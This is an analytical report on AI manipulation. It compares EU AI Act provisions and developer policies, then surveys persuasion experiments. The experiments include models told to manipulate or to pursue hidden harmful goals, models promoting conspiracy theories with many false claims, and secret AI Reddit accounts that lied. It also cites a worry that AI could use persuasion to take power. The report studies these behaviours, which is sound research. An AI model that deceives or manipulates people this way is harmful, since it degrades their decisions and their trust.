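The Commission's original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised the Parliament's version of June 2023 for leaving its central terms undefined. For example, it mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining them. The table compares their proposals with what followed.

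| Subject | Franklin and colleagues' proposal | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Protect all relatively stable psychological traits | The final article lists only age, disability and social or economic situation |
| Subliminal techniques | Include influence whose workings or effects people don't notice | The guidelines adopt nearly the same definition |
| Manipulative techniques | Look for an incentive, intent and covertness | The guidelines require neither human intent nor covertness |
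| Informed decision | Require understanding, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and awareness of the AI's influence | The guidelines require similar knowledge |
| Preferences | Ban distorting preferences as well as behaviour | The article still refers only to behaviour |
| Therapy | Limit the exemption to regulated digital treatments | The guidelines allow lawful treatment that meets medical standards and has explicit consent |

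The disagreement about intent is smaller than it looks. Franklin and colleagues defined intent in terms of behaviour, so a machine can meet the definition without having a mind, and they used it mainly to exclude accidents. The guidelines exclude similar cases by exempting incidental behaviour.

The omission of preferences matters more because, as Franklin and colleagues warned, a system could change what people want now and so change what they do much later, when nobody would connect the two. The guidelines mention effects on opinions and beliefs, but a regulator still has to find a distorted decision and a likely harm, so a news feed that slowly polarised its readers would be hard to prosecute. Whether a harm is "significant" is also still judged case by case.

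### Manipulation as a risk of the most capable models

Article 5 applies to what an AI system does to people. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help developers comply. Its chapter on safety and security lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

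The Code's definition covers models that enable "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions. This differs from Article 5 in three ways. A changed belief is enough, even if nobody has acted on it. The listed methods include persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting, so the influence need not involve a falsehood or a hidden technique. And the risk depends on what the model would enable, which a developer has to estimate before anyone has been harmed.

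Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A developer may use other criteria for a risk outside the four if tiers don't suit that risk, but it must use tiers for manipulation. It must then test the model, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should lie. A developer could comply by basing its tiers on how far a model shifts opinions in conversation or on how often it succeeds in a simulated fraud, and these measures might rank models differently.

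### The developers' own rules

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, mainly addresses the method of influence. Under the constitution, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also gives a rule of thumb that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the test of whether influence would still work if the target understood it.

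A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what it talks about or give it a different name, but can't turn it against its users. The constitution says users should be protected from manipulation against their interests, such as false urgency, whatever the business wants. A separate standard of honesty rules out even white lies, so the shop can't have Claude lie about the deadline even if it argues that a good sleeve at a fair price is in the customer's interest.

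OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly limits manipulation through rules about honesty. Under its 2025 versions, the assistant must not mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding facts that would materially change their understanding. It also must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, or produce material aimed at manipulating the political views of particular people or groups.

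OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model's capabilities call for special safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. A model at the highest level of that category could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in the April 2025 version, which reserved tracking for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left persuasion to be handled through the Model Spec, limits on political uses of its products and investigations of misuse.

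Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for its models. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Reaching the threshold is a reason for Google DeepMind to strengthen its safeguards, not an instruction to the model about how to treat a customer.

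### One false deadline under each rule

| Rule | Is the sale of the sleeve a breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No significant harm is likely |
| EU consumer law | Yes | The shop lied about availability to rush the buyer |
| Code of Practice | No | One small sale isn't a systemic risk |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | The assistant lied and created false urgency |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | The assistant misled the user |
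| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | No | It doesn't track persuasion |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | No | The stakes are far below the threshold |

The breached rules concern process harm. The others require an outcome, or a capability that could produce one. This division is mostly sensible, since fining companies €35 million for every small lie about a deadline would take up too much of a government's time. But it also means that a developer could pass every test of catastrophic manipulation with a model that constantly lies to customers.

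Judging by outcome is harder to defend in one of the guidelines' own examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards giving up smoking. The European Commission considers it outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Few people would object if the users had agreed to subliminal treatment. The guidelines also describe a language course that uses such techniques openly and with consent, which the Commission doesn't consider manipulative at all. But the description of the smoking chatbot doesn't mention consent. Without it, the chatbot would bypass its users' reasoning for their own good, which Anthropic's constitution would forbid and many smokers would resent.

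Conversely, the Code might cover influence that Anthropic's rule on manipulation allows. Suppose a model gives millions of voters accurate and relevant arguments for a policy that turns out to be disastrous. This would not break Anthropic's rule, provided that the selection of arguments didn't create a false impression. A regulator applying the Code might still worry about a model with that much influence, since the Code's list of methods includes persuasion. Whether this counts as harmful manipulation depends on the meaning of "distortion", which the Code doesn't define.

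## How far language models change what people believe and do

Before a developer can judge whether its model could distort people's beliefs on a large scale, it must know how far the model can change their minds. Researchers measure this by paying people to talk to a model and recording what they think before and after.

### How a persuasion trial works

Each participant first rates how strongly they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them either to a model that argues for the statement or to a control group, which usually chats with a model about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the people who heard the argument average 62 and the control group averages 52, the argument had an effect of 10 percentage points.

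People can also change their answers because they reconsider or read the question differently the second time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so such changes should be about equal in both. The control group therefore provides the baseline that is hard to find for a recommender system.

An effect of 10 points can come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

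The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, prefers to measure a model's influence on people through randomised trials. Having software count the persuasive arguments in the model's messages would be cheaper, but an AISI researcher argues in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the situation they are in.

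These trials measure efficacy, or how much an interaction changes what someone believes or does compared with a baseline. Efficacy doesn't by itself show manipulation, because a model could produce the same 10-point change by giving people sound reasons or by frightening them with lies.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran probably the largest trials of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

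They also compared different ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts which will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
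| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's later training mattered more than a tenfold increase in scale would have. Persuasive models also needn't be expensive. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the persuasive effect of a small Meta model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

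Personalisation had little effect, adding no more than one point to persuasion in any version tested. In one version, the researchers told the model what the participant thought about the issue and why. In others, they trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party.

Personal data could still do harm despite this result. Even a model without such data could tailor its replies to what the participant wrote, so the comparison was between some tailoring and slightly more. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, as it did with the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings.

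The most effective of the eight strategies was to fill the conversation with facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values), worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they tested against professionals, and rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a model combining the most persuasive options would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. In such conversations, models made about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% (six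 or seven) were inaccurate. In an average conversation, they made between five and six, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, not a cause of the persuasion. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false ones didn't predict a larger effect. Telling one model to make information up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

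Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates in recent American, Canadian and Polish elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Most Americans presumably had firmer views of their candidates. Still, Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) notes that these effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Here too, the models persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

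### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of these results shows whether a model persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using leading models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. British participants discussed one of ten policies by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

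| Human persuaders | Their effect | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

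Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters' effect rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

Limiting the length and speed of the models' replies made much more difference. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

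The slower models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

This makes it harder to say whether the models were using rational persuasion. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new one arrives every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Both are compatible with good reasoning. But people may also treat a large number of arguments as a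 sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are, and a model that relied on this would come closer to bypassing their reasoning. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the models' effect was still detectable after so long that it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

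### Why earlier studies found parity

A 2025 meta-analysis, which Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) attributes to Hölbling and colleagues, combined seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. According to Tadepalli, the studies' results varied widely, mostly because the studies differed in model, topic and whether they tested conversations or single messages.

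The trial with slowed-down models suggests that a model's lead over experts comes from how much it can write, an advantage it loses when limited to a single message of fixed length. A study that compared one short essay by a model with one by a person could therefore find them equally persuasive, even if the same model would be much more persuasive than the person in conversation.

The slowed-down models matched coached debaters, whose effect was about twice that of ordinary online workers, so length isn't the whole explanation. Models from 2025 and 2026 therefore seem to persuade better than an ordinary person even at human speed. Some of the studies in the meta-analysis used much older models.

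### Petitions and donations

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) is a December review of dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total. It covers what people do as well as what they believe, because participants can change their opinion on a scale without giving anything up.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models encourage British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades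 Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports the second result as a rise from about 21% to about 40%.

How much a model changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Telling a model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all of the strategies gained 23.7.

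Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' effects on opinions and on signatures involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did. Much of the models' effect was therefore to get existing supporters to act. A developer who tested only whether a model changes opinions would miss this influence.

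The comparison with professional canvassers also included donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6p, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

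Linch doubts that gifts of less than a pound reveal much about larger donations. People may well give away part of an unexpected bonus more readily than their own money. The result is better evidence that the models' advantage extends to simple actions than that the models could raise three times as much for a real charity.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand had earlier found that conversations with a model could reduce belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, for at least two months. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could also increase belief. They asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against it. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

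The researchers didn't include a group that chatted about something else, because earlier trials had found that such chats barely changed belief in conspiracy theories. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Effect when promoting the theory | False claims when promoting it | Effect when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 |
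| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | −25.3 |

Costello and colleagues allowed the models to lie, except where they told GPT-4o to be accurate. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. People rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the opposing model's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the promoting model.

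GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it, so only the fact-checks show that one group was hearing many more falsehoods. One difference in the pattern of change was that, with safeguards removed, GPT-4o moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but 7% when it argued for one.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when promoting the theory by roughly two-thirds, but left its effect when opposing the theory about the same. In 15% of conversations, the model no longer promoted the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it was still less persuasive than it had been without the instruction. It kept some influence by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering".

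GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly refused to promote the theories even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When they told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The other companies could presumably train their models to do the same.

People who had been misled also responded well to correction. In a second conversation after the first experiment, they learned that the model had deceived them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. One participant who talked to standard GPT-4o was initially 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, 99% sure after the first conversation, and 10% sure after the correction. But these corrections came immediately and addressed each false claim, and someone misled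 by a chatbot at home is unlikely to receive such a correction.

Participants in the last experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When the model promoted a theory, that share changed much less, even with models that had greatly increased belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

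### Outside the study

Tadepalli found very little sign that AI persuasion affected the American midterms of November 2026, though one would expect to see effects in elections if models can persuade people this well. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He also points to OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, none of which reached a substantial real audience.

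This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements, and the effect of an advertisement, however a campaign produces it, may differ from that of a conversation. OpenAI's report dates from 2024, when the models were much less capable.

Tadepalli's most relevant example is a campaign that had chatbots text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and at most a fifth of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average change across everyone texted would have been 0.17 points. In a trial, by contrast, everyone has agreed to talk and is paid for it. Tadepalli adds that volunteers may not hold their views very strongly.

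In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is fairly small because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Both writers are probably right about campaigns that have to approach strangers, but their objection is less convincing for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to influence its chatbot's users would already have their attention. Similarly, the analysts who adopted an AI agent's hidden preferences had gone to it for help with their work,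 not for its opinions.

Some evidence also comes from people who hadn't agreed to take part in a study. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by language models on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the AI accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. They also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the experiment unethical but more realistic for that reason, since people who want to manipulate others won't follow a university's rules. Still, the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, so the accounts could get people to listen more easily than a campaign could.

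In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) places current models somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and spreading ideas to large audiences. Linch argues that models could soon exceed the most persuasive people, and that AI systems might use this ability to take power. The trials can't settle that forecast, partly because nearly all of them measure a single conversation between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow. A chatbot that someone talks to every day might repeat its claims before that person has had ten months to forget them.

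## How experiments tell manipulation from persuasion

To find out whether a model manipulated people or persuaded them, researchers have to study the conversation as well as its effect.

### Propensity and efficacy

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both efficacy and propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. They treat propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as one for outcome harm.

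An AI system can have a high propensity to manipulate but low efficacy, or the reverse. Suppose one shop's AI assistant invents a deadline in half of its conversations, but customers always ignore it. Another shop's assistant does so in one conversation in a hundred, and the customer always buys. The first assistant has the higher propensity and the second has the higher efficacy. Someone who looked only at sales would miss the first assistant's lies, and someone who read only 20 transcripts would probably miss the second's.

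Measuring propensity requires a list of tactics to look for. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts the features that make a model persuasive into six groups.

| Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with the user, mirroring his behaviour |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating feelings |
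| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to his personality |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, misrepresenting its identity |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, scapegoating, making him doubt his own memory |
| Altering the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, cherry-picked facts |

Not everything on the list is manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation, for example, because an adviser who knows that someone has suffered from burnout can give him better reasons to take a break. But such knowledge could help a model frighten an anxious person. They also note that rational persuasion can lead to outcome harm, as when someone follows good advice about nutritious food and feeds a child something she is allergic to.

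Some researchers define output as manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They concede that this is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

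### Gemini 3 Pro with and without orders to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person did one of three tasks:

- **Policy.** Participants rated a national policy, such as investing in high-speed rail. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a bonus in the strategy they had chosen.
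- **Health.** They chose between two food supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower, gentler one. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

About a third of the participants talked to a model told to push them towards one side using manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to manipulate anyone and told it not to deceive people or make things up. The rest read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

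The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half of the remaining distance in that direction. They counted it as flipped if someone crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The table compares the models with the cards. In each cell, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal.

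| Outcome (odds ratio) | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or invested bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the policy task, 232 people flipped after talking to the hidden-goal model and 276 didn't, so the odds were 0.84. With the cards, 174 flipped and 379 didn't, so the odds were 0.46. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. The share of people who flipped rose by less, from 31% to 46%, or about 1.45 times.

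The models clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance, but the evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Both models significantly increased petition signing and the investing of bonuses, but not donations, requests for advisers or orders for supplements.

In the health task, 50% of participants who could strengthen their preference did so after talking to the hidden-goal model, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. In finance, the figures were 42% and 17%. Much of the large gap between the odds ratios for finance and health therefore arose because the cards were far more effective in the health task. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this was because they presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it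 had been given.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the model given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on some other group.

When ordered to manipulate, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often, but it was not significantly more successful on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three tasks, the orders made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health.

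Particular cues also had no consistent relationship with success. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The appeals to guilt may not have caused the smaller changes, since a model may make them because someone is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct these results for the number of correlations they tested.

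The efficacy figures can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people or persuaded them, because they include the effect of any good arguments the model made. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. In the policy task, more than 90% of the hidden-goal model's responses contained none of the eight cues, yet it changed about as many minds as the model told to manipulate. Most of its influence on people's policy views therefore probably didn't depend on those cues.

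The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only five. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to act and to give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the places where people will use it. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons don't show that the model's effect differed by country, because they pool the people who talked to a model with those who read cards. They show only that Indian participants responded differently to the tasks, in which they also considered different policies and funds.

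### What the list of cues leaves out

The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group, casting doubt on a person's surroundings, casting doubt on their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Most of them come from the manipulative strategies row of El-Sayed and colleagues' table. A model that flattered people, posed as a doctor or quoted only the favourable findings of a study could therefore have a propensity of zero.

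Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who considered them the most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate. False authority still looks like an important omission, because in *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, appeals to authority had the strongest effect of the cues tested, and people took longest to recover from them.

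Several of the definitions also require a judgement about the facts. An appeal to fear counts only if the model exaggerates or invents a danger, so the scorer has to know how dangerous the thing really is. Maligning a group includes blaming it unfairly, and people who disagree about a policy often disagree about who is to blame. To follow the scoring instructions, scorers have to separate fair appeals to emotion from unfair ones, which is the same problem the philosophers face.

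The scoring model agreed with expert labels on 94.8% of clear examples. It agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the scorer had flagged. That set contained no obvious negatives, so 57.3% understates how well the scorer does on ordinary conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues reply that, on a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed more with the scoring model than with laypeople. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.05 with the laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even 0.15 is close to chance, so the problem may lie in the concept as much as in the scorer. The contrast between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either number alone because the same scorer produced both.

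### Choices with a right answer

Researchers can also avoid labelling tactics by giving people a problem with a best answer and seeing whether an AI system leads them away from it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* with 233 people, each of whom considered three situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker for a buyer with a fixed budget, and others chose how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

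Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the buyer's budget and one with an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of each participant's personality. The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative assistant was told to promote a particular harmful option. It got 100 points for that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third assistant had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

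| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For changes to a harmful option, h was between 0.64 and 0.68 in all four comparisons with the neutral assistant. The percentages for products in the paper's abstract, 62.3% and 35.8%, differ slightly from those in the table, but the effect sizes match the table.

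These percentages include changes from one harmful option to another, so not everyone in the first and third rows ended up worse off. After using the neutral assistant, participants made harmful changes in 28.3% of product choices, which Sabour and colleagues think may reflect biases in the model. But the gap between the assistants is too large for either point to explain.

The list of tactics made almost no difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But they instructed even the assistant that had no list to reason about each person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so it was already trying to manipulate people. The experiment shows only that GPT-4o didn't need a list of tactics to do so. An assistant with a sales target and no such instructions might behave differently.

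Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative assistant described it as helpful. Nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives, but some raised the subject themselves. In the product task, 13% of those who talked to the manipulative assistant did so, as did 29% of those who talked to the one with the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%.

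The assistant with the list favoured pleasant tactics. It tried to make people feel good in 46% of its messages about emotional problems and 30% of those about products, but used guilt in only 5% and 2%. A count based on Google DeepMind's eight cues would include the messages that used guilt but miss most of those that tried to make people feel good.

### Invented stakes

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study chose on behalf of an imaginary person, and nobody bought anything. People may defer to an assistant more readily when someone else's money is at stake and the experiment takes an hour. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial setting may not capture how people really decide. They chose it to protect participants, and for the same reason they excluded anyone with a mental or physical illness. This exclusion removed some of the people a manipulative assistant might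 harm most.

Google DeepMind's study came a little closer to real decisions, because participants believed they could lose bonus money. But the supplements, funds and campaign groups were fictitious, and the bonuses were worth a few pounds at most. Changing one's mind about high-speed rail, in either direction, is also not a harm.

Akbulut and colleagues reply that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in order to measure it. They treat small changes as a sign of larger risks, and argue that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't establish how the effect changes as the stakes rise. For example, someone who would risk a £1 bonus on a chatbot's advice might ask a friend before moving his pension.

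### Revealing the hidden goal

A different experiment comes closer to separating manipulation from persuasion directly, by checking whether a model's influence survives once people understand it.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a model pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, explained how each one worked and revealed the incentives behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people who used an ordinary chat window.

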